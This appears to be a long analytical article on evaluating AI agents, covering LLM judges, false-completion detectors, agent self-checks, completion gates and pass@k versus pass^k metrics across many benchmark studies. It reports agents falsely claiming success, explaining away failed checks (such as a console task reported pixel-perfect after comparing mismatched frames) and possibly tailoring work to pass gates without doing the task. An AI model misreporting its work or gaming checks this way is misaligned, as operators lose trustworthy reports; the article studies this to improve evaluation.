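Giving the older judges a stronger model made them pass fewer failed runs but reject more successful ones. The Universal Verifier passed the fewest failed runs on both sets. It passed 1% on the set its designer used while improving it, so the 8% on the outside set is the better guide. On the outside set, it agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

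A simple judge can be more accurate than a more elaborate one. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared six judging methods on 931 runs by phone agents. A simple method, which shows the model 48 screenshots spread over the run, matched the human verdict in up to 90.9% of runs and often beat purpose-built methods. Human annotators agreed with each other in 88.4% of comparisons. Showing 192 blurrier screenshots at the same cost made the judge less accurate. One model tended to reject successful runs and another to pass failed ones, so two judges with similar accuracy could give very different counts of false completion.

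Judges also do better with explicit criteria. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), the judge receives notes listing each task's subgoals and assesses them one by one. Its agreement with human raters was 0.84 to 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures are somewhat inflated because cases that the raters found ambiguous count as agreement. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) reports that its judge and a human agreed on 96% of 941 criteria. Both studies needed a definition of success for each task beforehand, as a deterministic checker would, so the judge only saves the work of turning that definition into code.

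The largest improvement may come from letting the judge look for evidence itself. In *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), judges assessed 516 runs, some with only the trajectory and others with tools for searching the web or inspecting the files, database or application that the agent had left behind. *AJ-Bench* scores judges by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number out of 100. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's score from 59 to 72 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64 to 77. DeepSeek with tools scored higher than every model without them, including much stronger ones. Having judges reason more did not reliably help.

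The judge in *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's completion message as "asserted" evidence, which may suggest where to look but can never establish that a requirement is met. A file, a database record or a later screenshot is "attested" evidence. If the task was to save a note, a screen with the right text shows only what the agent typed, so the judge would need to read the file to check that the note was saved.

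This judge rejected about 80% of agents' false completion reports across three benchmarks. On OSWorld, it passed 14% of failed runs, compared with 28% for a judge that used only the trajectory. It reached no verdict on 18% to 30% of runs, depending on the benchmark. The researchers count these runs as rejections, so the rejection rate partly reflects missing verdicts. When it reached a verdict, it agreed with the benchmark's own checker 89% to 95% of the time.

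### When false completions are rare

A judge or detector that works well on a test set can still produce mostly false alarms in use. Test sets often contain about as many failures as successes, but a good agent may fail in only a few runs out of a hundred. Naagarajan and Streif give the example of their activation detector, set to flag 10% of successful runs. If 5% of all runs fail, 25% of its alerts are correct, but if 1% fail, only 6% of its alerts are correct.

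If 10 of 1,000 runs fail, the detector catches about 6 of them but also flags 99 of the 990 successes, so about 6 of its 105 alerts are correct. The table applies the same arithmetic to three of the judges' results.

| | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Alerts that are correct if 25% fail | if 5% fail | if 1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation detector | 63% | 10% | 68% | 25% | 6% |
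| Universal Verifier, outside set | 92% | 31% | 50% | 14% | 3% |
| RUIBench judge, Claude Code's claims | 70% | 4.6% | 84% | 45% | 13% |
| RUIBench judge, Codex's claims | 81% | 1.3% | 95% | 77% | 39% |

(The RUIBench rows concern false claims among completion claims, and the other two concern failures among all runs.)

When failures are rare, the share of successes wrongly flagged matters more than the share of failures caught. The Universal Verifier misses the fewest failures but would give the least useful alerts, because it rejects almost a third of successful runs. That strictness suits a developer who is choosing successful runs to train a model on and can discard some good ones. An operator with a small team of reviewers needs a verifier that rarely flags successful runs, even if it misses more failures.

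When errors are rare, a judge can agree with humans on most runs without being good at detecting errors. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, tested one judge on the agent's work and another on mistakes by the simulated user. The first passed only 2 of the 56 runs that people had failed. The second agreed with a human in 77% of runs, but the human had found no mistake in 90 of the 100 runs, so a judge that always answered "no mistake" would have agreed 90% of the time.

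### Estimating the outcome and reading it

Suppose an operator has 1,000 customer-service runs, 70 of them false completions, and a detector that performs as well as Advani's did on familiar tasks. Reviewing the 100 most suspicious runs would uncover about 50 false completions. About 20 more would remain among the 900 unreviewed runs. To estimate that number, the operator would have to check the end state of a random sample of the unreviewed runs.

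A better detector would make fewer errors but could not guarantee that it made none, because two runs with identical transcripts can leave different end states. It can also score two runs with the same end state differently because the agents worded their closing messages differently.

A deterministic checker makes neither mistake because it reads the database. If its definition of success is right, it finds all 70 false completions. However, someone has to write that definition for each task, which is practical for a fixed set of test tasks but rarely for whatever customers ask.

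Judges that inspect files and databases read the real state, but a language model chooses what to check and what counts as success, so they may look in the wrong place or reach a different verdict on the same case next time. They also need access to the system while it is still as the agent left it. A transcript detector needs only the log, so an operator can run it on months of old conversations whose databases have since changed.

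## Checks made before the agent stops

If a check finds a fault while the agent is still running, the agent can repair the work, whereas a judge or detector that reads the finished transcript can only flag the failure. The agent may test its own work before it claims completion, or a completion gate outside the agent may test it, in which case the harness accepts the claim only if the work passes.

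### How well agents check their own work

After reaching a complete solution, agents went on to check it in 99.5% of runs, according to *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The study ran ten models three times on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, using a harness whose base prompt does not tell the model to verify its solution.

To find out how useful those checks were, the researchers had to know whether the solution was correct when the agent tested it. They used three language models to find the earliest point in each trajectory at which the agent had a complete solution. They then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's own tests on the result.

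The agents' first round of checks revealed a fault in 61% of the wrong solutions and missed it in nearly all the rest. Of the solutions that passed these checks, 48% were wrong. When the checks revealed a fault, the agent repaired it by the end of the run only 49% of the time.

| | Average of ten models | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First complete solution is correct | 32% | 49% | 49% | 12% |
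| Wrong solutions in which the agent's checks reveal a fault | 61% | 50% | 58% | 70% |
| Solutions passing the agent's checks that are wrong | 48% | 36% | 33% | 70% |
| Revealed faults that the agent repairs | 49% | 75% | 71% | 24% |
| Final result is correct | 57% | 79% | 78% | 27% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 missed a larger share of their own wrong solutions than the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B did, perhaps because their mistakes are subtler and less likely to crash the program. A solution that passes a stronger model's check is still more likely to be correct, because stronger models produce more correct solutions to begin with.

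These figures describe only the first round of checks, and agents often keep working after it. In 100 typical runs by GPT-5.5, about 49 first solutions are correct and 51 are wrong. The agent's checks reveal faults in about 25 of the wrong ones, and it repairs 19 of those. That makes 68 correct solutions, but the agent finishes with about 79, so it must have fixed roughly ten more that were still wrong after the first round. The 48% is not a false-completion rate, because some of those solutions changed before the agent claimed to be done.

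The rates also depend on the language models that annotated the runs. On a test set of 20 trajectories, these models matched human-corrected labels 77% to 87% of the time.

Self-checking works best when the agent can run much the same test as the checker. In one task, GLM-5.2 had to complete and compile a formal proof that addition is commutative, so it did not have to invent a test. Its first version did not compile, but the error message showed where the proof failed, and the agent corrected it.

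Training can improve self-checking. Luo and colleagues had a smaller Qwen model produce a solution, had GLM-5.2 take over to check and repair it, and then trained the smaller model on GLM-5.2's part of the run. For three Qwen models, this raised the share of tasks solved by 10 to 17 percentage points. On average, a little over half of the gain came from work done after the first complete solution, and the rest came from better first solutions, which the training had not targeted.

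### Tests that are too weak or badly aimed

Installing research software is a harder case, because a program can start without being able to do what it was built for. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 51 tasks. For each task, the model got a bare machine, a research paper and the paper's code. After each attempt, a hidden checker runs a small version of one of the paper's experiments. The best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 51% of the tasks.

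The agents failed 181 runs. They ran out of time or steps in 79 and stopped by choice in the other 102. Each agent also had to write a short report on the setup. In the 102 runs where they stopped by choice, the agents reported success in 60, partial success in 32 and neither in 10.

The three strongest models reported success in all 32 of the failed runs that they chose to end. In each of these runs they had carried out a substantial test, such as running a training command or the program itself. The two weakest models tested their work less thoroughly and reported success in only 28 of the 70 failed runs that they chose to end.

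One of the tasks was to install AdaLoRA, a method for fine-tuning language models. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the method's own library, tried it on a toy model, saw the test pass and reported success. The hidden checker ran the paper's script on a real language model and crashed because the agent had not installed a package the script needs. The toy model did not use that package, so repeating the agent's test would not have exposed the problem.

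Many of the agents did only basic testing, perhaps partly because the benchmark's instructions were to run "a simple test".

Li and colleagues read all 45 failed runs by Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 4 in a harness called openJiuwen. In 35 of them, the agent ended with a final report claiming that it had verified every requirement. Even if it made the same claim in all 18 of its successful runs, about two-thirds of these claims (35 of 53) were false.

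In three of the 35 runs, the agent noticed a discrepancy but explained it away, for example as a defect in its own test program. Each time, the benchmark's checker then failed the agent's work on the same point.

The other cases are harder to catch, because the agent's test did pass. One task was to design the chip for an 8-bit game console so that its video output matched a reference image pixel by pixel. The agent did not have the reference image, so it wrote its own model of the console and compared the chip's output with that. Genuine repairs cut the mismatch to less than a hundredth of its original size. The agent then compared frame 60 from its model with frame 40 from the chip, got a mismatch of zero, and reported pixel-perfect output. The benchmark's checker found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. In another harness, the same language model fixed the remaining defect and passed.

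The AdaLoRA test was too weak and the console test compared the wrong things, but both agents had the same underlying problem. They could not see the hidden test, so they had to derive their own from the task. Because an agent bases its work and its test on the same understanding of the task, a requirement it overlooks will probably be missing from both.

This also explains why a reminder has little effect. The openJiuwen harness prompts the model to re-check every requirement before finishing, and did so on 54 of Kimi K3's 63 tasks. In the pairs of runs that Li and colleagues compared closely, the reminder led to extra testing but never decided the outcome. On the console task, the agent repeated the same faulty comparison for seven more turns. A more useful instruction would give the agent a specific condition to test, such as a script that must run to the end.

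### Tests at the wrong moment

A test that checks the right thing can still mislead if the agent runs it only once. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) had agents repair faults in live software, including a messaging service and an online shop. After the agent finishes, their checker monitors the service for three minutes under continuing traffic, then restarts the affected part or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts.

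In a stress test, the researchers changed one task so that a process outside the agent's reach brought a database fault back about once a second. No repair could last, so the only honest report was that the fault remained. In 17 runs, agents reported the fault resolved 11 times and unresolved 6 times. All 11 false reports followed a test write that succeeded in the brief gap before the fault returned. The checker marked all 11 of these runs as failed. On the unmodified task, the agents repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs.

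The stress test shows how one successful test can lead an agent to make a sincere but false claim. The researchers built the fault to defeat a quick test and used a single agent configuration, so the result does not measure how often this happens in practice. Writing to the database repeatedly for a minute would probably have exposed the fault.

Bad timing is common in the main benchmark too. In 756 of the 1,948 failed runs, the agent declared the work finished while the service was still outside its normal limits. In 782 runs, some of which are also among the 756, the repair was in place when the agent declared the work finished but did not survive a restart or the next trigger. An agent could catch the first problem by watching the service for longer, but it would have to restart the service to catch the second.

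More checking can also do harm if it leads the agent to keep changing the system. Fu and colleagues looked at runs in which the agent had made every change in the reference solution. When the agent then left the system alone, 70% of runs passed, compared with 53% when it made further changes. In some of the runs with further changes, the agent may have continued because the system was still faulty, but in others it broke a working repair, for example by raising a connection limit past the permitted maximum.

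### A gate on the completion claim

A completion gate takes the decision to stop away from the agent. Ying, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Coati*, built one into an agent that runs as an app on an Android phone. It works in four steps:

1. The agent claims that it has completed the task.
2. The app collects evidence that it recorded itself: the current screen, the last screen from every other app the agent used, and a log of any action that the agent repeated over a list.
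3. A separate call to a language model compares this evidence with what the task asked for.
4. If the model accepts the claim, the run ends. If it rejects the claim, the agent receives the reason and continues. If the audit cannot run, the app reports the task as unverified.

The researchers tested the agent on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks with its own evaluator, which inspects the state of the apps. In one trial without the checks, 9 of the agent's 112 completion claims were false (8.0%). In three trials with the checks, 16 of 299 accepted claims were false (5.4%).

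Chance could explain this fall of a third, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (about 4% to 15% for the first figure and 3% to 9% for the second). The version without the audit also lacked the checks that Coati makes after each action, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the audit from the effect of those checks.

The audit rejected 61 claims over the three trials. The agent went on to solve 40 of those tasks and reported failure in the other 21. Some of the rejected claims were probably true, so the audit may not have rescued all 40 tasks. It rejected about 20 claims per trial, while the version without it made only 9 false claims in its trial. The success rate also did not rise, averaging 86.5% with the checks compared with 89.7% without them.

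The success rates support this. They imply that about 301 of the 348 runs with the checks succeeded, but only 283 of the accepted claims were true. About 18 successful runs must therefore have ended without an accepted claim, compared with about one in the trial without the checks. Wrong rejections could account for many of these, although some agents may have run out of steps.

In two of Coati's runs, the audit made mistakes because it lacked evidence. In one, the task was to hide every car listing marked as sold. An early version of the agent hid one of six, and the audit accepted its claim to have finished because the other five were below the visible part of the screen. In another run, the agent changed the app correctly, but the audit rejected its claim three times because no single screen showed all six items. The developers then gave the audit the log of repeated actions, which includes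 whether the agent reached the end of the list. After this change, the agent hid the sold listings correctly in all five test runs.

### A check before each retry

A gate can also control a single action within a run. Suppose an agent sends a welcome message to a customer and gets a timeout. The server may have sent the message even though its reply never arrived, so an agent that assumes the send failed and retries could send the message twice.

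*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a small program that runs between the agent and its tools to prevent this. After an unclear reply, the program checks the system's state to see whether the action took effect. If it did, the program tells the agent that the call succeeded. If not, it repeats the call with a label that lets the server recognise a duplicate request. If the state is still unclear, for example because the database is slow to show new data, the program waits and checks again.

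They tested this in a simulator with two tasks. One was to create a customer record, activate it and send one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. They ran each version of the agent 25 times at each fault level. At the highest level, the share of customer-record runs with a duplicated side effect fell from 72% to 20%, and the success rate rose from 64% to 100%. On the invoice task, duplicates fell from 76% to 20%, while success was already at 96%.

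In the customer task, the agent succeeded in all 25 runs but duplicated something in 5 of them, so the success measure must have allowed some duplicates. For example, a checker that reads only the customer's final status would miss a second welcome message.

Checking seems to matter more than retrying. In a separate comparison on the customer task, an agent that always retried succeeded in about 58% of runs. An agent that checked the state and never retried succeeded in about 80%, and one that checked first and retried only if necessary succeeded in about 72%.

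The improvement over an ordinary agent may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the researchers instructed the comparison agent to retry without checking. They also wrote the check for each task by hand, and anyone using the method on other tools would have to do the same.

### What a proof can guarantee

Some harnesses let the agent stop without any check. The documentation for DeepSeek's harness, for example, describes a task as complete when the agent declares it complete. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) sets out a design in which the agent's declaration has no effect on whether the task counts as complete, and proves that the design works as intended.

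In this design, the agent makes an attempt, and a gate then checks the resulting files. The harness records the gate's verdict in a permanent log. If the gate passes the work, the harness reports the job as done. If the gate rejects it, the agent tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The gate must be separate from the agent, its code must sit in files the agent cannot change, and it must never receive the agent's transcript.

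The proof follows the possible paths through this procedure. Only one line can return "done", and it does so only when the gate has just passed the work and the harness has logged the verdict. The agent's statements are not an input to the gate or to that line, so they cannot affect the result. The same argument applies to each part of a job with several parts, so whenever the harness reports the whole job as done, the log contains a pass for every part. Anyone with the run's files can confirm this without repeating the run.

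The proof does not establish whether the work deserved to pass. One gate written by Bhardwaj and colleagues checked that a set of accounts balanced and that every transaction had a category. An empty set of accounts meets both conditions, so an agent could have passed by deleting everything. The prompt prohibited deleting rows, but the gate did not check for deletions. The same weakness let an agent that did nothing pass τ-bench tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 gates with this kind of flaw in their own published catalogue, all of which had passed review.

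The researchers repaired the gates and tested them on 209 deliberately damaged results, none of which passed. But they had used the same damaged results to find the gates' faults and guide the repairs. When they froze the gates and introduced new kinds of damage, the gates wrongly passed 23.3% of the damaged results. A gate's performance on known kinds of damage can therefore be a poor guide to its performance on new ones.

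The proof also assumes only that the agent and the gate are separate programs. If the same model wrote both, they may contain the same misinterpretation of the requirement. The gate would then pass the faulty work, as the agents' own tests did in DeployBench, even though every condition of the proof was met.

### Why the gate should not keep the score

A gate differs from an evaluation because it changes the outcome of a run instead of only measuring it. If the same check is used for both, every claim it accepts counts as true, so the measured false-completion rate is zero. If Coati's audit had supplied the score, all 299 accepted claims would have counted as successes, but AndroidWorld's separate evaluator found that 16 of them were false.

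The problem gets worse when the agent can try again after a rejection. Suppose an agent completes a task correctly in half its attempts and always says it is done. A gate passes all correct work and 20% of incorrect work, and the agent gets up to four attempts. If the attempts are independent, the results are as follows.

| | No gate, one attempt | Gate, up to four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that truly succeed | 50% | 81% |
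| Accepted completion claims that are false | 50% | 17% |
| Success rate according to the gate's own check | 60% | 97% |

Each attempt has a 50% chance of producing correct work that passes and a 10% chance of producing incorrect work that passes, for a 60% chance of passing overall. The chance that at least one of four attempts passes is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%. One in six accepted results is wrong, so the true success rate is about 81%.

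The gate is worth having in this example because it raises the true success rate by 31 percentage points. But its check overstates success by 16 points, compared with 10 when the agent had only one attempt, because each extra attempt gives incorrect work another chance to pass. Real agents may do worse, since they see the gate's reasons for each rejection and can adjust their work to satisfy the gate without completing the task.

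An evaluator should judge the final state with a check that neither the agent nor the gate has used, ideally one based on different evidence. For a coding task, the gate could run some of the tests, and the evaluator could keep the rest hidden for the final check. If an operator has only one good check, it is usually more useful as the gate, and people can audit a random sample of its verdicts.

An evaluator can measure what a gate contributes by running the same tasks with and without it and applying the separate check to both sets of results. Within a gated run, each attempt after the first starts from what the previous one left behind, and the agent knows why that one was rejected, so a run with four attempts counts as one run, not four. Estimating how reliably the gated agent succeeds requires many runs, each from the original starting state.

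## What repeated runs measure

When an evaluator runs every task 20 times, each task gets a success count between 0 and 20. The average of these counts shows how often the agent succeeds, but not whether the failures are spread over all the tasks or confined to a few that the agent always fails. Two other measures, pass@k and pass^k, depend on how the failures are spread.

### Two measures from the same counts

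Evaluators work out pass@k (the chance of at least one success in k runs) or pass^k (the chance of k successes in k runs) for each task and then average over the tasks. If an agent completes a task with probability p on every run, independently of its other runs, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k.

For a single run, pass@k and pass^k both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. On τ-bench's shop tasks, for example, Yao and colleagues measured a single-run success rate of 61% for GPT-4o and a pass^8 of about 25%. The two names are easy to confuse. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) labels the 25% figure "pass@8", which can never be lower than the single-run rate.

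An evaluator does not know p, only that c of n runs succeeded. The standard estimates come from counting groups of runs. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k runs out of n. Of these groups, C(c, k) contain only successes and C(n − c, k) contain only failures. For each task, the estimates are therefore

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Both estimators are unbiased, meaning they would average out to the true value if the evaluator repeated the whole experiment many times. They need at least k runs of each task.

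An agent might solve one task in all 20 runs and another in 10 of 20. There are 4,845 ways to pick four runs out of 20. For the second task, all four runs succeed in only 210 of those groups, so its pass^4 is 210/4,845, or about 4%.

| | Task solved in 20 of 20 runs | Task solved in 10 of 20 runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| pass@4 | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| pass^4 | 100% | 4% | 52% |

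Raising the average success rate to the fourth power would give 0.75⁴, or 32%, which is far too low. That calculation is right only for an agent that succeeds 75% of the time on every task. An agent that always solves three tasks in four and never solves the other also averages 75%, but its pass^4 is 75%. Anything between 32% and 75% is possible, so the average alone does not determine pass^k. The agent that succeeds 75% of the time on every task has the higher pass@4, at 99.6% compared with 75% for the other agent.

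### Twenty runs of 507 business tasks

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on their benchmark, Thinkingbox, which has 507 tasks in five simulated businesses: an online shop, a hotel company, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. They ran every task 20 times with each model, for 10,140 runs per model.

As in τ-bench, a language model plays the customer or employee, and a program compares the whole final database with the one correct end state. In 30 of the tasks, a language model also judges the agent's final message, for example to check that it does not reveal confidential information. A run passes only if it meets every condition. Runs that end in a system error count as failures.

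Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, at 66.5%, but its pass^20 was 47.5%. The gap was much larger for Kimi-K3, which had an average success rate of 57.4% and a pass^20 of 17.6%.

| | Average success | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Tasks solved in some runs | Tasks solved in none | Published pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 | 30.6% |
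| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 44 | 386 | 77 | 11.75% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, so a leaderboard that showed only averages would place them side by side, but Astra's results are much more consistent. On three-quarters of the tasks, Astra either succeeded in every run or failed in every run. Kimi-K3 did so on only a fifth. Kimi-K3 therefore has the higher pass@20 (94% against 71%), while Astra has a much higher pass^20.

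Kimi-K3 solved all but 31 of the 507 tasks at least once, so at least 116 of the 147 tasks that Astra never solved can be solved. Astra may lack an ability that these tasks need, or it may read some requests in a reasonable way that the checker rejects every time. Li and colleagues tried to remove tasks with more than one defensible outcome, but someone would have to read the runs to find out which explanation is right.

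pass^20 is also very sensitive to mistakes by the simulated users. In an automated audit of 19,390 of their messages, 6.3% appeared to contain an unsupported or contradictory statement. (Two human reviewers each confirmed only about half of the flagged messages they read, so the true share may be lower.) If the simulated user spoiled just one run in 100, a flawless agent would have a pass^20 of 82%.

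### Why the published pass^20 is too high

GPT-5.2 solved 44 of the 507 tasks (8.7%) in all 20 runs, but its published pass^20 is 11.75%. For Kimi-K3, the corresponding figures are 13.4% and 17.6%. The differences come from the choice of estimator.

With 20 runs and k = 20, there is only one group of 20 runs to pick, so the unbiased formula gives a task 1 if every run succeeded and 0 otherwise. This makes pass^20 the share of tasks solved in every run. Li and colleagues instead use a plug-in estimator, (c/n)^k, which treats the observed success rate as the true one. A task solved in 19 of 20 runs then scores 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, instead of 0. Grok-4.3 therefore has a pass^20 of 0.72%, although it failed every task at least once.

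They chose the plug-in estimator because the unbiased one is zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. This is a real problem, but the plug-in estimate is too high on average, and a smaller k would be a better solution. With 20 runs and k = 5, the unbiased estimate is positive for every task with at least five successes and still uses all the runs.

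Opus 5's published figure seems to follow the other method, because it is exactly 241/507, and the plug-in formula should have added something for the 160 tasks that Opus 5 solved only some of the time. If so, its published lead over Astra (47.5% to 46.9%) comes from comparing two different estimates. By the share of tasks solved every time, Opus 5 leads by 47.5% to 45.6%, a difference of ten tasks.

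### Failed runs that look finished

Li and colleagues also tested how many failed runs a weaker check would have accepted. They used 12 of the models, which failed 79,853 of their 121,680 runs.

| Weaker check | Failed runs that meet it |
|---|---|
| The agent ends the run with a final message that contains the completion marker and no question | 84.9% |
| It also made at least one call that changes data | 80.9% |
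| The last tool result also shows no explicit error | 67.2% |

Even if every successful run had ended cleanly, about 62% of the runs that ended cleanly would have been failures. An operator who counted every normal finish as a success would have badly overestimated these agents' success rate.

These figures are not rates of false completion, because an agent can also end a run cleanly by explaining that it could not do what the user asked. The study did not sort the final messages by what they claim. In 477 of the tasks it did not check the message, so an agent that made the right change but described it wrongly would still pass.

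An evaluator who records the agent's claims can use the same formula to measure how consistently it avoids false completion. Suppose an agent passes 12 of 20 runs, admits failure in 3 and falsely reports success in 5. Its pass^4 is C(12, 4)/C(20, 4), or 10%. The chance that four runs contain no false completion is C(15, 4)/C(20, 4), or 28%. An operator who can deal with admitted failures may care more about the second number.

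### When a language model grades the runs

A similar gap between one run and several appears in everyday tasks. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks based on requests to personal assistants, such as choosing a restaurant for a group from emails, saved web pages and booking records. It tested 12 models in five harnesses, leaving out one pairing of model and harness, and ran each task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 53,100 runs.

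| | Average of all pairings | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Success in a single run | 44.4% | 62.5% |
| pass@3 | 61.2% | 75.1% |
| pass^3 | 28.2% | 48.8% |

The difference between pass@3 and pass^3 is the share of cases in which an agent solved a task in some but not all of its three runs, which was 33% on average. Koc and colleagues found that a pairing's overall success rate varied much less across the three repetitions of the whole task set, with a median standard deviation of about two percentage points. Failures on some tasks and successes on others nearly cancel out over a large set, so a leaderboard score can stay nearly the same while results on individual tasks change between runs.

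Some of the inconsistency may come from the grading. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judges 90 of the 100 tasks against a list of typically seven or eight criteria, and a run must meet all of them to pass. When the researchers had 40 unchanged results judged repeatedly, 6 received both a pass and a fail. If an agent did equally good work in three runs and the judge randomly passed such work 90% of the time, the agent's measured pass^3 would be 73%.

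Thinkingbox's comparison of databases is deterministic, so it cannot add noise from inconsistent judging. In ShellBench, the evaluator would have to judge each saved result several times to separate the judge's inconsistency from the agent's.

Consistency also depends on the success criteria, as the restaurant task shows. Agents picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs but met all nine criteria in only 152. In 331 runs, the only fault was that the answer did not name the files behind the decision. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the agent, this happened in eight of nine runs in the Codex harness and one of nine in OpenClaw. These agents would look highly reliable to anyone who cares only about the restaurant, but most of them score very poorly on the benchmark.

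### Longer tasks

Reliability should fall as tasks get longer, because more steps can go wrong. In the simplest model, a task has m steps, each of which succeeds with probability s, independently of the others. A single run then succeeds with probability s^m, and pass^k is s^(mk). Succeeding on all k runs of a task is therefore as likely as completing one task k times as long. At 99% per step, an agent completes a 20-step task 82% of the time and has a pass^4 of 45%. For an 80-step task, the figures are 45% and 4%.

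Khanal and colleagues tested the effect of task length with ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, sorted by how long a person would need. They ran each model on each task three times in each of two harnesses, for 23,392 runs in all. The success rates below are for the simpler harness.

| Estimated time for a person | Average success in a single run |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
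| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% |

The paper defines a "reliability decay curve" that would show pass^k at each task length, but its main results by length are single-run success and partial credit. These results show that agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but not how much less consistent the agents are.

The effect of task length depends on the kind of work. From the shortest to the longest tasks, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. One likely reason is that the time a person needs for a task doesn't reliably predict how many steps an agent needs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length.

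A high success rate on short tasks also doesn't guarantee a high success rate on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate of the ten models on the shortest tasks (94.9%) but only the fourth highest on the longest (66.7%).

Khanal and colleagues also argue that success falls faster than the simple model predicts, because an agent that has made one mistake tends to build on it. Mistakes may well build on each other, but their comparison does not establish it, because eight of the ten models solved more of the longer tasks than predicted. The prediction treats a task of 30 minutes to 2 hours as four short ones. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the shortest tasks, so it should have solved 0.758⁴, or 33%, of the longer ones, and it solved 22%. Mistral 24B should have solved about 29% and solved 63%.

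Another of their measures, the "variance amplification factor", divides the variance of success on the longer tasks by the variance on the shorter ones. They take a high value as a sign that an agent's results vary more from run to run. But the formula uses the variance between tasks. An agent that always solved the same 80% of the long tasks and always failed the rest would have a high variance even though its results never changed from run to run.

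Much of the measure follows from the success rate, because outcomes of 0 and 1 with an average of p have a variance of p(1 − p). Qwen3 32B solved 72.7% of the shorter tasks and 48.8% of the longer ones. By this formula, the variance on the longer tasks is 1.26 times the variance on the shorter ones, the same as the published factor.

### Consistency as a separate score

An agent that fails a task every time is useless for that task, but its operator knows what to expect. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore try to measure reliability separately from success in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton University study. They define 12 metrics in four groups: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, how well an agent predicts its own failures, and safety.

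The metric closest to pass^k is *outcome consistency*. For a task with an observed success rate of p, it is

(2p − 1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The formula starts from the variance of the outcomes, p(1 − p), divides it by the largest value it can have, 0.25, and subtracts the result from 1.

| Success rate on a task | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
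| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 1 |

Outcome consistency is meaningful only alongside the success rate, because an agent that always fails scores as fully consistent. In Thinkingbox, the weakest of the 18 models, MiniMax-M2.5, succeeded in 0.19% of its runs and failed every run on 504 of the 507 tasks. Its outcome consistency would be at least 0.99, the highest of all the models.

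The score also depends on the number of runs. With only a few, chance alone makes an agent look more consistent than it is. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but it would score 0.2 on average with five runs per task and 0.05 with 20. Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable. An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in the formula, which Rabanser and colleagues later corrected.

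The researchers ran 15 models five times on each of 165 GAIA questions and 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks, leaving out 24 airline tasks in which earlier researchers had found errors. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Outcome consistency was modest throughout, and the newest models did not reliably improve on it in both benchmarks. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Many agents did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

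Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to attempt a task, so their runs differ more. A simpler explanation is the formula, which gives a small model a perfect consistency score on any hard task it fails every time. Comparing consistency only on tasks that both models solve at least once would help to distinguish these explanations.

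### Choosing between pass@k and pass^k

Yao and colleagues link pass@k to discovery and pass^k to reliability. A programmer who asks for several versions of a function needs only one that works, and can use unit tests to find it. Reliability matters more when a customer asks for a refund, because the agent handles that request in a single run.

pass@k is the right measure when three conditions hold: something can recognise a successful run, failed runs do no lasting harm, and k runs are affordable. The last condition can favour a cheaper model. In ShellBench, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 61.4% of runs at an estimated $0.19 each, and GPT-6 Astra in 62.5% at $1.10, so five attempts by Sol cost less than one by Astra.

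If the check that picks out the successful run is unreliable, pass@k overstates how often the user will get a successful result. With no check, the user has to take the first run, so their chance of success is the single-run success rate.

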